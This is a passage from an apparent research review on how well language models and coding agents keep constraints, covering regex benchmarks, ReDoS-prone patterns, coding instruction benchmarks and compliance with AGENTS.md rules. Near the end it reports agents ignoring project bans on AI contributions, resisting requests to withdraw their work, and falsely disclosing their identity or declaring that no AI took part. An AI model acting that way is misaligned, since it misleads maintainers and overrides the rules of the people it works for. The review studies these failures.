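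Solutions to some of the full-match tasks may also have been in o3-mini's training data, since models train on public code. A program that searched a collection of 334,716 existing regexes for ones that fitted the examples scored 98.1% on these tasks, slightly better than o3-mini. Çakar and colleagues suggest that someone has already solved nearly every task of this kind. The program scored lower on partial-match tasks, at 65.1%.

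o3-mini's patterns fitted the examples but often gave different results from the developers' own patterns on other strings. Çakar and colleagues generated strings from each pattern and counted how often the other gave the same result. The average score, where 1 means the same result on every generated string, was 0.65 on full-match tasks and 0.38 on partial-match tasks.

Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the model was wrong. Many patterns can fit a handful of examples, and the developer's may not be the best one. For example, one task involved loopback addresses, which begin with 127 and which a computer uses to refer to itself. The developer's pattern accepts any one to three digits in each of the remaining places, so it accepts "127.300.1.1", which is invalid because no part can exceed 255. The pattern from o3-mini enforces that limit, so it disagrees with the developer's but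 is more accurate.

The experiment's design also lowers agreement, because the researchers asked for one deliberately strict pattern and one deliberately loose one. Agreement did not rise with accuracy either. RFixer, which repairs regexes without a language model, agreed with the developers more than o3-mini did on partial-match tasks (0.53) but classified only 55.9% of the test strings correctly. The task does not determine which pattern is right for a string that is not among the examples.

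### Shortening a pattern without changing it

No such doubt arises in Jin, Hahn and Han's benchmark, where the model receives a regex and has to find the shortest one that is equivalent to it. This sets two requirements at once, one on meaning and one on length. To know the right answers, the researchers had to compare each regex with all the shorter ones, so they kept to short patterns over four letters. They then tested large open models on 50,000 patterns and three commercial models on 100:

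| Model | Patterns | Same meaning | Same meaning and shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50,000 | 39.8% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50,000 | 54.3% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 47% | 29% |
| OpenAI o1 | 100 | 98% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100% | 91% |

Some failures were very simple. One pattern, in ordinary notation, was `a|a|b|(a|b)(b|c)`, which can be shortened to `(a|b)(b|c)?`. GPT-4o answered `a|(a|b)(b|c)`. It correctly removed the repeated "a" but also removed the standalone "b", so the new pattern no longer accepts the string "b".

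Success on one pattern was also a poor predictor of success on another with the same meaning. Jin and colleagues tested models on 50 groups of 20 equivalent regexes, with every regex in a group having the same shortest forms. On average, Llama-3.3 fully shortened 4.5 of the 20 in each group, and Qwen2.5 fully shortened 3.8. A model that understood what the patterns meant would presumably have been more consistent.

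The reasoning models did much better. The tested versions of GPT-4o and o1 are from the same company and date from November and December 2024, so a long period of progress can't explain the gap between them. The gap widened on 100 longer patterns whose shortest forms are unknown. GPT-4o preserved the meaning in 2% of cases, o1 in 86% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 87%.

Models that did well on short patterns did not always do well on longer ones. The researchers also trained BART, a small language model, on more than a million solved examples. It preserved the meaning of 87% of the short patterns, far more than the large open models did, but only about 0.1% of the longer ones.

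None of these studies tested a frontier model (one of the most capable available) released in 2026. The most recent commercial model they tested is a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025. The reasoning models did much better than the others, so the high error rates in Query4Regex probably overstate how often the strongest models of late 2026 go wrong. But 100 short patterns, none of which contains a lookahead, are not enough to show how often those models still make mistakes.

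### Correct patterns that run too slowly

A regex can accept exactly the right strings and still be dangerously slow. Many regex engines, including Python's, use backtracking, which means that when one way of matching the text fails, they return to their last choice and try another. For some patterns, the number of ways to try grows exponentially with the length of the text. Programmers call this catastrophic backtracking.

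Siddiq and colleagues give the example `A(B|C+)+D`. It matches an "A", then one or more B's and C's in any order, then a "D". Suppose the text is "ACCCX". There is no "D", so the match has to fail, but the engine doesn't know that yet. The inner `C+` can take any number of C's, and the outer `+` can repeat it, so there are four ways to divide up the three C's:

- all three at once
- two, then one
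- one, then two
- one at a time

After each of these, the engine looks for a "D", finds an "X" and goes back. Each extra C doubles the number of ways, because it can either join the group before it or start a new one. For *n* C's there are 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> ways. The times below assume an engine that tries 100 million of them per second:

| Number of C's | Ways to divide them | Time to reject the text |
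|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 5 microseconds |
| 20 | 524,288 | 5 milliseconds |
| 30 | 537 million | 5 seconds |
| 40 | 550 billion | 1.5 hours |
| 50 | 563 trillion | 65 days |

If a website uses such a pattern to check what visitors type, anyone can tie up its server by submitting a line of about 50 characters. This is called a regular expression denial-of-service attack, or ReDoS.

The pattern `A[BC]+D` is safe. It takes B's and C's one at a time, so there is only one way to divide them up, and the time to reject a text like this one grows in proportion to its length. But it accepts exactly the same strings as the dangerous pattern, so the equivalence check can't distinguish them. Ordinary tests are also likely to miss the problem, since their strings are usually short. An engine that runs the dangerous pattern as an automaton avoids the problem because it reads each character only once.

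To find out how often models write vulnerable regexes, Siddiq and colleagues generated 7,620 patterns with each of four models, once from the original descriptions and once from clearer ones. They then ran two detection tools, ReDoSHunter and ReScue, on the results. The ranges cover the two sets of descriptions:

| Model | Flagged by ReDoSHunter | Flagged by ReScue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.2–3.5% | 0.2–0.3% |
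| Text-DaVinci-003 | 3.6% | 0.3–0.5% |
| Phi-1.5 | 5.1–6.3% | 0.1–0.2% |
| T5, trained on regexes | 44.0–47.8% | 0.1–0.2% |

The tools' counts differ widely. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, ReDoSHunter flags more than ten times as many patterns as ReScue, and for T5 it flags hundreds of times as many. T5 is clearly the worst model by ReDoSHunter's count, but ReScue flags fewer of T5's patterns than of GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

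The tools work differently, which probably explains part of the gap. ReScue uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of strings and keeps those that slow the pattern down most. It can miss attack strings, so its counts are likely to be too low. ReDoSHunter first analyses the pattern to find possible weaknesses, then generates strings to exploit them. Siddiq and colleagues consider ReDoSHunter the better detector. Even so, developers who ran only one of these tools could judge the risk very differently depending on which they chose.

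The risk also grows with the number of patterns a developer requests. When GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote ten patterns per problem, ReDoSHunter flagged at least one on 9–10% of problems. All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so current models may have different rates. A flagged pattern does harm only if it runs on a backtracking engine and an outsider can choose the input text.

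## How often do models break constraints in ordinary code?

Published failure rates for ordinary code vary almost as widely as those for regexes, even though following several constraints at once should be easier when each can usually have its own lines than when a regex has to fit them all into one. GPT-4o met every constraint on 66% of tasks in one benchmark and on 21% in another, although the second had fewer constraints per task. Much of that gap comes from which constraints the researchers chose.

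### Seven constraints per task

Gunnu and colleagues took the 1,000 Python tasks in CIFE from four existing collections, which include real chatbot conversations, data-science exercises and problems that need several libraries. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked out the constraints already in each request and proposed new ones. After filtering the list, the researchers merged it into the text of the request and gave the result to 14 models. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the code kept each constraint, and whether it was completely correct, partially correct or wrong. These are the results for eight of the models:

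| Model | Soft rate | Strict rate | All constraints kept and code correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.1-2B | 69.1% | 17.7% | 5.5% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 82.4% | 39.3% | 15.2% |
| Granite-3.3-8B, with reasoning | 84.4% | 44.9% | 20.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 90.8% | 60.7% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 63.8% | 31.0% |
| Phi-4 | 91.5% | 63.7% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 65.6% | 47.9% |
| o3-mini | 96.7% | 84.0% | 72.0% |

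The six models with soft rates above 90% had strict rates between 59% and 84%. The paper's abstract gives a lower range of 39–66% for strong models, which it describes as having soft rates above 90%. That range leaves out o3-mini, and the 39% comes from a model with a soft rate of 82%.

The last column is the researchers' combined score, which counts an answer only if the code keeps every constraint and is completely correct. A missed edge case is enough to fail it. A model's constraint score is a poor guide to whether its code works. More than a quarter of GPT-4o's fully compliant answers failed on correctness. Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 kept all the constraints equally often, but Phi-4's code was correct more often.

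Gunnu and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size, mainly because o3-mini beat GPT-4o by 18 points on the strict rate. But those two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI has not published the size of either. The gain from reasoning was under 6 points between the two versions of Granite-3.3-8B, which are a cleaner comparison.

GPT-4o-mini helped write the constraints, which probably made them easier to follow. In the paper's worked example, a developer asks for a web application to manage an inventory. Three of the seven final constraints come from the request, and GPT-4o-mini added the other four. Its additions include returning the right status codes and sending replies in JSON, a standard data format. A competent model might well do both without being told. Another addition is to validate inputs "to prevent injection attacks and ensure data integrity", which is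 hard to judge with a single yes or no. Human annotators nevertheless gave the constraints average scores above 4.8 out of 5 for being relevant, objective and limited to one requirement.

The judge is fairly reliable on single constraints (its agreement with human annotators has a kappa of 0.83), but the strict rates are less certain. If the checked sample resembled GPT-4o's answers and disagreements were independent, the judge and an annotator would agree on all seven verdicts for a task about 84% of the time, so the strict rates could be several points too high or too low.

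### Fixed rules in place of a judge

Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-IF*, avoided this problem by using only constraints that a program can check. They wrote 30, most of them based on rules from Ruff, a widely used Python linter (a program that checks code for style and common mistakes without running it). Examples include keeping lines to 79 characters and describing every function in a set format. They added five constraints to each of 1,140 everyday programming tasks and 1,055 contest problems, and tested 31 models. The table shows strict rates on the everyday tasks:

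| Model | 1 constraint | 3 constraints | 5 constraints | 5, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 88.8% | 64.2% | 46.8% | 42.1% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 57.1% | 41.3% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5 | 82.9% | 54.0% | 34.4% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 48.2% | 30.7% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 39.6% | 20.8% | 30.7% |

In the first three columns, the model received all the constraints with the task. In the last column, it wrote the code first and then received the constraints one by one, revising its code each time. The second method usually led to better compliance, though not for Claude 4 Opus. GPT-5 had the best strict rate on contest problems with five constraints, at 41% when it received them together and 50% when it received them one at a time.

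These constraints are harder to follow than a typical developer's. Zhong and colleagues generally removed any constraint that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed more than 90% of the time, unless it made the code less likely to work. Some of the limits are unusually tight. One rule limits functions to as few as two branches, while Ruff's default limit is 12. Models would probably score higher on a representative sample of requests.

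Adding constraints also made the code slightly worse. With five constraints at once, the share of everyday tasks on which the code passed its tests fell by about 6% on average, compared with the same tasks without constraints. When the constraints came one at a time, it fell by about 9%, perhaps because each revision is another chance to break something. The effect varied by model, and Claude 4 Opus did slightly better with five constraints at once than with none. A few failures may come from problems with the tests rather than the code. For example, one constraint replaces Python's `open` function with a newer equivalent, and the researchers warn that this can make code fail a test that substitutes its own version of `open`.

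The order of the constraints mattered a little. When GPT-4o received five constraints together, it followed the first 79% of the time and the third 71% of the time. When it received them one at a time, it followed the last one most often.

### Which constraints models break

The widest comparison of constraint types comes from *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025), which introduces a benchmark called MultiCodeIF. It has 1,526 tasks with a single constraint each, in 14 programming languages. Scripts check most of the types, and GPT-4 Turbo judges the rest. The first column of figures below averages Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and the second averages two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B:

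| Category | Example | Large models | Small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounding code | Use the method in this code | 78% | 61% |
| Environment | Use the pandas library | 77% | 68% |
| Example to imitate | Follow the style of this code | 71% | 40% |
| Algorithm | Use divide and conquer | 64% | 43% |
| Scenario | Write for a programming contest | 64% | 30% |
| Coding style | Name variables in snake_case | 58% | 44% |
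| Data structure | Hold at most 100 elements in the list | 53% | 43% |
| Inputs and outputs | Return a list | 51% | 41% |
| Code quality | Make the code readable | 46% | 4% |

According to the paper's abstract, models mostly keep explicit constraints and mostly break implicit or abstract ones. The table only partly supports this, because the large models kept constraints like "Return a list" only about half the time, even though such constraints are fully explicit.

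Some of these failures may be checking errors. The scripts analyze the structure of the code, so they might miss that a Python function returns a list if the function doesn't declare it. The code-quality scores depend on how GPT-4 Turbo rates readability. They range from 67% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 27% for DeepSeek-R1, a surprisingly large gap between two models whose overall averages differ by less than 3 points. The paper doesn't report how often the scripts' or GPT-4 Turbo's results matched human judgments.

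The ranking also differs between benchmarks. In CIFE, models did relatively well on handling input, output and errors. They had the most trouble with security and privacy, and with optimization, which covers requirements such as a limit on running time.

Yan and colleagues found other weaknesses when they tested models on CodeIF, an earlier benchmark of 1,200 tasks in Java, Python, Go and C++, with about 13 constraints each. Models often ignored naming rules, line limits and prohibitions. For example, they sometimes used `if` statements when told not to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best strict rate, 44.4%, which fell to 36.2% on the harder half of the tasks. DeepSeek-V3 had a much better soft rate (82% against 73%) but a slightly worse strict rate, so which model looks better can depend on the measure.

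A model's habits may explain some of these differences. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* used 12 tasks, each with four conventional constraints and two that the researcher expected to go against how models usually write code. One of the latter was to keep styling in separate files, although models tend to write it inline. Models followed more than 99% of the conventional constraints, and nearly all the failures were on the others. If this holds more widely, a category's score depends mostly on how many of its constraints require something unusual.

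### Adding more constraints

Strict rates fall at different speeds as constraints accumulate, depending on whether the constraints are related. Failures on Zhong and colleagues' constraints appear almost independent. On everyday tasks with five constraints each, Claude 4 Opus met 85.6% of the individual constraints. If failures were independent, the strict rate would be 0.856<sup>5</sup> ≈ 46%, and the measured rate was 46.8%. This is plausible for style rules, since a line that is too long has little to do with a missing description.

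MultiCodeIF shows a different pattern, with failures tending to occur together. It added constraints one by one to tasks about data structures. GPT-4o's strict rate fell from 54.5% with one constraint to 35.2% with two, 26.1% with three and 18.8% with four. With four, it met 42.4% of the constraints individually, so its strict rate would have been about 3% if failures were independent. The constraints often concern the same part of the program, so code that uses the wrong structure probably also breaks the rules on which operations to use and how many elements to store.

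*ComplexIF* (2026), which tests general instructions over several turns, also reports a steep decline. Most models' pass rates with three constraints are about a third of their rates with one.

GPT-4o appears in four of the coding benchmarks, which makes it possible to compare them:

| Benchmark | Constraints per task | Soft rate | Strict rate | Main method of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFE | About 7 | 92% | 66% | LLM judge |
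| CodeIF | About 13 | 75% | 38% | LLM judge |
| SWE-IF, everyday tasks | 5 | 73% | 21% | Linter |
| MultiCodeIF, data structures | 4 | 42% | 19% | Scripts |

The benchmark with the fewest constraints has the lowest strict rate. CIFE and SWE-IF used the same August 2024 version of the model, so an update can't explain the gap between them. The constraints probably account for most of it, since GPT-4o-mini wrote many of CIFE's to suit the task, while Zhong and colleagues removed the easy ones from SWE-IF. A model's strict rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the constraints. The checking may account for some of the gap too, because a linter fails code for a single line that is one character too long, which an LLM judge could easily overlook.

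### Telling the model what it broke

A developer who notices a broken constraint can point it out and ask for a correction. The MultiCodeIF researchers tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. When an answer failed its check, the model received the original request, its own code and the constraint it had broken, and wrote a new version. It had up to four chances:

| Model | First answer | After 1 correction | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
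|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.0% | 71.2% | 76.5% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o | 62.1% | 70.6% | 74.2% | 77.6% | 78.6% |

Claude fixed 55% of its failures within four rounds, and GPT-4o fixed 44%. In the first round, each model fixed only about 22%. The starting scores match those on the single-constraint tasks, which suggests that each model had just one named problem to fix, so 22% is low. Either the models often couldn't fix the problem, or the check was rejecting code that was already right.

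The experiment has no comparison group in which the model tried again without being told what was wrong, so some of the gain may come from having several attempts. The researchers also don't report whether the repaired code still worked, and Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that revisions sometimes break code.

### Models from 2026

All the models in the benchmarks above date from 2025 or earlier, except in the study of compact constraints, where a frontier model followed 94.4% of constraints when each task had six. Newer tests mostly use coding agents, so their scores aren't directly comparable with scores for single answers.

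The newest detailed figures come from Wen and colleagues, who tested 11 models in September 2026. Each conversation lasted 5 to 10 turns, with about 13 constraints in force per turn. The models worked as agents in the Claude Code harness:

| Model | Soft rate | Strict rate | Strict rate, turns 1–2 | Strict rate, turns 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 80.4% | 12.7% | 27.6% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 8.7% | 19.0% | 2.3% |
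| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.7% | 6.4% | 14.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0% | 11.1% | 28.1% | 0.0% |

Even in the first two turns, which are the closest to a short exchange, no model kept every constraint in more than 28.1% of turns. GLM-5.2's narrow lead deserves some caution because several of the researchers work at Zhipu AI, which makes the model.

Checking errors could explain much of why these strict rates are so low. The checkers disagreed with human annotators on about 8% of constraints. If half of those disagreements were constraints wrongly marked as broken, and the errors were independent, even a flawless agent would get a perfect score in only about half of its turns. The measured rates are far lower, so the agents clearly do break constraints often, but the exact rates are less informative than they seem.

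The agents almost always followed simple, fixed constraints, such as which character encoding to use or where to put a file. They did much worse on exact quantities, on naming and programming style across a whole project, and on coordinating several steps. Replacing an earlier constraint caused more failures than adding a new one, possibly because the old constraint was still in the conversation.

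The agents met functional requirements more reliably than constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied 90.2% of the functional requirements and met all of them in 37.0% of finished projects, compared with a strict rate of 8.7% on constraints. A developer who only tried out the finished program would therefore miss most of the broken constraints.

In a different test, slightly newer models followed individual rules somewhat more often. Huang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 followed 85.9% of the rules, GPT-5.5 followed 83.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 75.4%. Many of those rules are written in a project's files and apply to every request.

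## Do coding agents obey a project's standing rules?

A context file gives coding agents standing instructions for a software project. It is usually named AGENTS.md, which many agents read, or CLAUDE.md, which is specific to Anthropic's Claude Code. Because the rules apply to every task, a one-line request can come with dozens of unstated constraints. Agents obey these rules more often than not, but there are many they seem never to obey, and others never reach the model.

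### What context files contain

The website for the AGENTS.md format gives two short sample files. One requires single quotes and no semicolons in the code. The other requires the agent to fix errors until every test passes and to follow a set format for the titles of pull requests, which are proposed changes submitted for review before they join the main code.

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) covered 22,854 popular code repositories on GitHub. In October 2026, 26.3% of them had a context file, which gives coding agents instructions, named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the top folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. The median project's instructions ran to 818 words, and 98.2% of projects included at least one rule. The most common subjects were code conventions, building the software and how the agent should work. About three quarters of the instructions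 gave no reason. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and Kashiwa, 2025), an earlier study of 2,303 context files, found test procedures in 75.9% of them but few safeguards for security or speed.

Projects often have contradictory rules. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Truong, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two Python web frameworks, Django, which requires an issue number in the message describing each commit (a saved set of changes), and Flask, which forbids one. Zarzycki found a similar split over crediting AI tools. Rules on commit messages prohibit it more often than they require it, while rules on pull requests more often require it. No single default satisfies every project, so an agent has to read each project's rules.

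### How the rules reach the agent

The harness usually loads the context file. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md in the folder where the session starts and any in the folders above it. It loads one from a subfolder only when the agent works with another file there. The text reaches the model as a user message, and Anthropic describes it as "context, not enforced configuration". Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads its instruction files once per run, starting with the top folder. By default, it stops adding files when they reach 32 KiB, roughly 30,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*.

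Small details can keep a rule from loading. For example, Claude Code by default reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md. A private CLAUDE.local.md also counts, so a developer who adds one for personal preferences stops the team's AGENTS.md from loading. Many projects also keep rules in documents for human contributors, such as CONTRIBUTING.md, which the agent has to open itself.

Standing rules are harder to apply than a request because most of them are irrelevant to any one task. In Truong and colleagues' benchmark, about a quarter of a project's rules, or 23 on average, applied to a typical bug fix, and the agent had to work out which ones. Standing rules also have lower priority than a request. According to the AGENTS.md site, a user's explicit prompt overrides the file, and the file closest to the edited code takes precedence if two files conflict. Anthropic, by contrast, warns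 that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules.

Standing rules are more likely to survive a long conversation than instructions given only in the chat. When Claude Code compresses the conversation to save space, it reloads the project's main context file, but chat instructions can be lost. Anthropic recommends keeping each context file under 200 lines because longer files reduce compliance. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested files of 25 to 500 lines, but found that the amount of code the agent had already written in the session had the largest effect.

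### Rules checked against real commits

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) measured compliance in real projects. They collected 621 versions of context files from 268 public repositories and linked them to 6,541 commits that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex made while each version was in force. The files come from Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' collection, so the results probably describe the agents of 2025, not current ones.

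A language model picked out every possible instruction in the files, and the researchers narrowed the list in stages:

| Stage | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Possible instructions | 14,902 |
| Stated explicitly | 10,324 |
| Describes a concrete action | 8,726 |
| Leaves a trace in the files or the commit | 6,552 |
| Has an accepted checking script | 4,123 |
| Has at least one commit to check | 2,053 |

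The fourth stage removes many process constraints, even clear ones such as "Run the linter", because the finished files don't show whether the agent followed them. The results therefore cover rules about the code much better than rules about how the agent works.

To turn an instruction into a check, a second model wrote ten scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair meant to obey the instruction and the other to break it. The researchers accepted a script if it handled at least two pairs correctly and another script succeeded on most of the same pairs. They then ran it on every real commit that touched a relevant type of file, for a total of 18,594 checks.

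The mean compliance rate was 59.8%, but the median was 100%. The two differ so much because agents followed most instructions either every time or never. They followed 54.4% of the instructions in every commit checked, 37.3% in none, and 8.3% in some.

Small samples explain part of this split. The median instruction had only three relevant commits, and 26.3% had just one, which can only give a score of 0% or 100%. But of the 819 instructions with at least five commits, 86.2% still scored 0% or 100%. If agents had followed each of these instructions 60% of the time, independently for each commit, fewer than 9% would have had such scores. A reviewer who sees an agent obey several rules therefore can't assume that it obeys the others.

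Compliance also varied by subject. These are the categories with at least 40 instructions:

| Category | Instructions | Mean compliance | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% | 100% |
| Build | 48 | 67.5% | 100% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% | 100% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% | 100% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% | 100% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% | 37.5% |
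| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% | 0% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% | 0% |

When the researchers dropped instructions with few commits, the only difference between categories that stayed statistically significant was that agents followed instructions about implementation details more often than instructions about testing. The low figure for development process, which covers things like commit formats and branches, comes from 50 instructions, only seven of which had five or more commits.

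Copilot followed its instructions 66.0% of the time on average, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. The gap between Copilot and Claude Code remained among instructions with more evidence. However, the researchers didn't adjust for the kinds of rules in each agent's files, so Copilot may have had easier ones.

### Errors in the checking scripts

One of the researchers reviewed 94 accepted scripts and found that 67 (71.3%) checked what the instruction required. If the same share of the scripts behind the results did so, the true mean could in principle be anywhere from 31% to 89%. It would reach those extremes only if every faulty script were always wrong in the same direction, but the known errors go in both directions.

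The most common fault makes a script too strict. For example, a context file may illustrate a naming rule with a particular name, and the script then accepts only that name. Other errors make scripts too lenient. About 62.3% of the accepted scripts report compliance when a commit contains nothing relevant to check. The researchers filtered out many such commits by file type, but a rule about one Python file would still count as obeyed when the agent changed a different one.

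The scripts also check whole files, not just the agent's changes, so an agent can be marked down for a violation that was already there or credited for compliant code that someone else wrote. This could exaggerate the always-or-never pattern, because a script that checks the same old lines after every commit will keep returning the same result. A faulty script that returns the same result whatever the code contains could also exaggerate it.

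Finally, the study did not test agents without the instruction. An agent that uses the required naming style may have copied it from the surrounding code. Huang and colleagues address this problem by separately scoring against-default rules, which require something the model would not do unprompted.

### Rules about AI contributions

Some open-source projects have written rules specifically for AI, because it makes plausible changes cheap to produce but hard to review. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested four agents on 106 bug reports and similar issues from 49 such repositories. Each issue tested one of four rules:

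- refuse to contribute, because the project bans AI-generated work
- disclose that an AI helped
- verify the change by running the required checks
- hand over a particular step to a human

The agent received the issue and a copy of the project, and had to produce a fix and a pull-request description. In one condition the researchers left the project's files unchanged. In another they added a sentence to AGENTS.md, which the harness loads, reminding the agent that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the project's policy. In a third they added the relevant rule word for word. The table shows how often each agent complied:

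| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Unchanged | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuse | Reminder | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Refuse | Rule quoted | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Disclose | Unchanged | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| Disclose | Reminder | 14% | 31% | 60% | 37% |
| Disclose | Rule quoted | 20% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| Verify | Unchanged | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
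| Verify | Reminder | 48% | 8% | 84% | 46% |
| Verify | Rule quoted | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| Hand over | Unchanged | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No agent refused or handed over a step without help. The reminder raised disclosure for the two GPT models but not for the others, and it barely affected refusal. Quoting the rule raised disclosure more than the reminder did, except with DeepSeek. Verification hardly changed in any condition, so it probably depends on each agent's habits. Most cells contain 25 to 30 runs, but the hand-over results are based on only 9 or 10 per agent. Even 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as 11.6%.

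Some disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, and some agents ticked a box declaring that no AI had taken part. A check only for the presence of a disclosure would have passed the wrong signatures.

Yang and colleagues also gave each agent one chance to correct a violation, after telling it which rule it had broken. Counting the runs that had already complied, compliance reached 55–97% for disclosure rules and 90–100% for verification rules. But when asked to withdraw a banned contribution, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7 of 30 cases, DeepSeek in 4 of 27, GPT-5.3-Codex in 2 of 30 and GPT-5.5 in none of 30. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions to add to their work but resist instructions to undo it.

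The refusal test is harsh. The user had asked for a fix, and according to the AGENTS.md site, a user's request overrides the project's file. The agents also never sent their contributions to the real projects. An agent that fixed the bug and warned the user about the ban would have failed the test, though many users would find that response the most helpful. This defence doesn't apply to the last experiment, in which the message explicitly asked the agent to withdraw its work.

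### Rules never read and rules read but broken

An agent can break a rule because the model never received the rule's text, or because it received the text and didn't act on it. The first cause was far more common in Yang and colleagues' unchanged condition. Excluding projects whose harness loaded the rule automatically, agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, and 242 of the 248 violations occurred in runs where the agent never opened it. Some agents may still have seen part of a rule, because the researchers filled in the pull-request description with the project's template.

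The two causes need different fixes. When the researchers put the disclosure rule where the harness would load it, three of the four agents disclosed much more often. Many of their earlier failures therefore came from not seeing the rule. But the ban on AI contributions produced almost no refusals, even when the model had its exact text.

Truong and colleagues compared the two causes across a wider range of rules. They turned 823 requirements from the documentation of 12 Python projects into checking scripts, then gave four models 500 bug-fixing tasks in each of two harnesses. In one condition, the prompt linked to the rules and told the agent to look at them first. Agents tried to fetch the rules in 28.9% of runs and obtained at least some of the text in 12.6% of runs. Some attempts failed for technical reasons, such as a limit on how much output the harness passes to the model.

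In the other condition, the rules were in a local file, which agents opened in 91.6% of runs. When they did, the model received almost the whole text. These are the average compliance rates in one of the harnesses, OpenHands:

| Rules about | Agent has to fetch them | In a local file |
|---|---|---|
| Git and commits | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Pull requests and releases | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Tests | 71.0% | 74.6% |
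| Documentation | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Programming style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| AI contributions | 20.6% | 30.7% |

Giving agents the rules in a local file removed nearly three quarters of the commit-rule violations, so most of those failures came from agents not having read the rules. Compliance with style rules barely changed because the models already followed most of them by default. Agents mostly broke the rules on AI contributions even when they had the text, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' results on refusal.

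Across all rules and both harnesses, the violation rate fell from about 43% to 34%. By this measure, missing text accounts for only about a fifth of the violations. Some of the rest may be checking errors, since reviewers accepted only 87.2% of a sample of the scripts. The local file also held up to 167 rules for one project, so the relevant part wasn't easy to find even with the text available. Code that passed all its tests still broke an average of 6.6 rules per task, down from 7.7.

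Voria and colleagues can't separate the two causes in the same way, because they know which version of a context file was in force but not whether its text reached the model before each commit.

### Do context files help agents finish tasks?

Agents that follow a context file don't necessarily finish more tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories. Each agent attempted every task with no context file, with a model-written one, and with the developers' own. The agents also attempted 300 tasks from popular repositories, with and without a model-written file.

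The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could be chance (*p* = 0.21). Model-written files lowered it by 2% on the first set of tasks and 0.5% on the second, which could also be chance. The developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones (*p* = 0.038). Model-written files raised costs by 20–23%, and the developers' files raised them by up to 19%.

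The context files affected what the agents did. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Projects that mention uv are more likely to need it, but agents also used such tools more with a context file than without one. With a context file, they also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Most context files included an overview of the project, but these overviews didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

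The evidence is mixed on whether instruction files save time and tokens, the units of text a model processes. Voria and colleagues cite an experiment by Lulla and colleagues in which agents with an AGENTS.md file took 28.6% less time and used 16.6% fewer tokens. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) notes that earlier work reporting such savings didn't control for how the text reached the agent.

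Gloaguen and colleagues counted a task as successful if the code passed its tests. The tests can't show whether an agent followed the project's rules for naming or commit messages, so a context file could be worth its cost without improving the success rate. The researchers therefore recommend limiting context files to requirements that the README, a project's general introduction, doesn't already cover, such as unusual conventions.

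## Why do models drop constraints they have been given?

Some rules never reach the model, such as those in policy files that agents don't open. But models also break constraints that are in the prompt, as when they skipped the last operation in Query4Regex. This has at least five possible explanations, and several could be true together. A model may fall back on its usual habits, lose track of a rule during a long session, struggle with too many rules at once, or put finishing the task ahead of the rule. Its training may also have rewarded passing tests and little else.

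### Default habits

Models have default ways of writing code and reporting on their work. If these defaults cause violations, models should break rules that conflict with their defaults more often than they break other rules.

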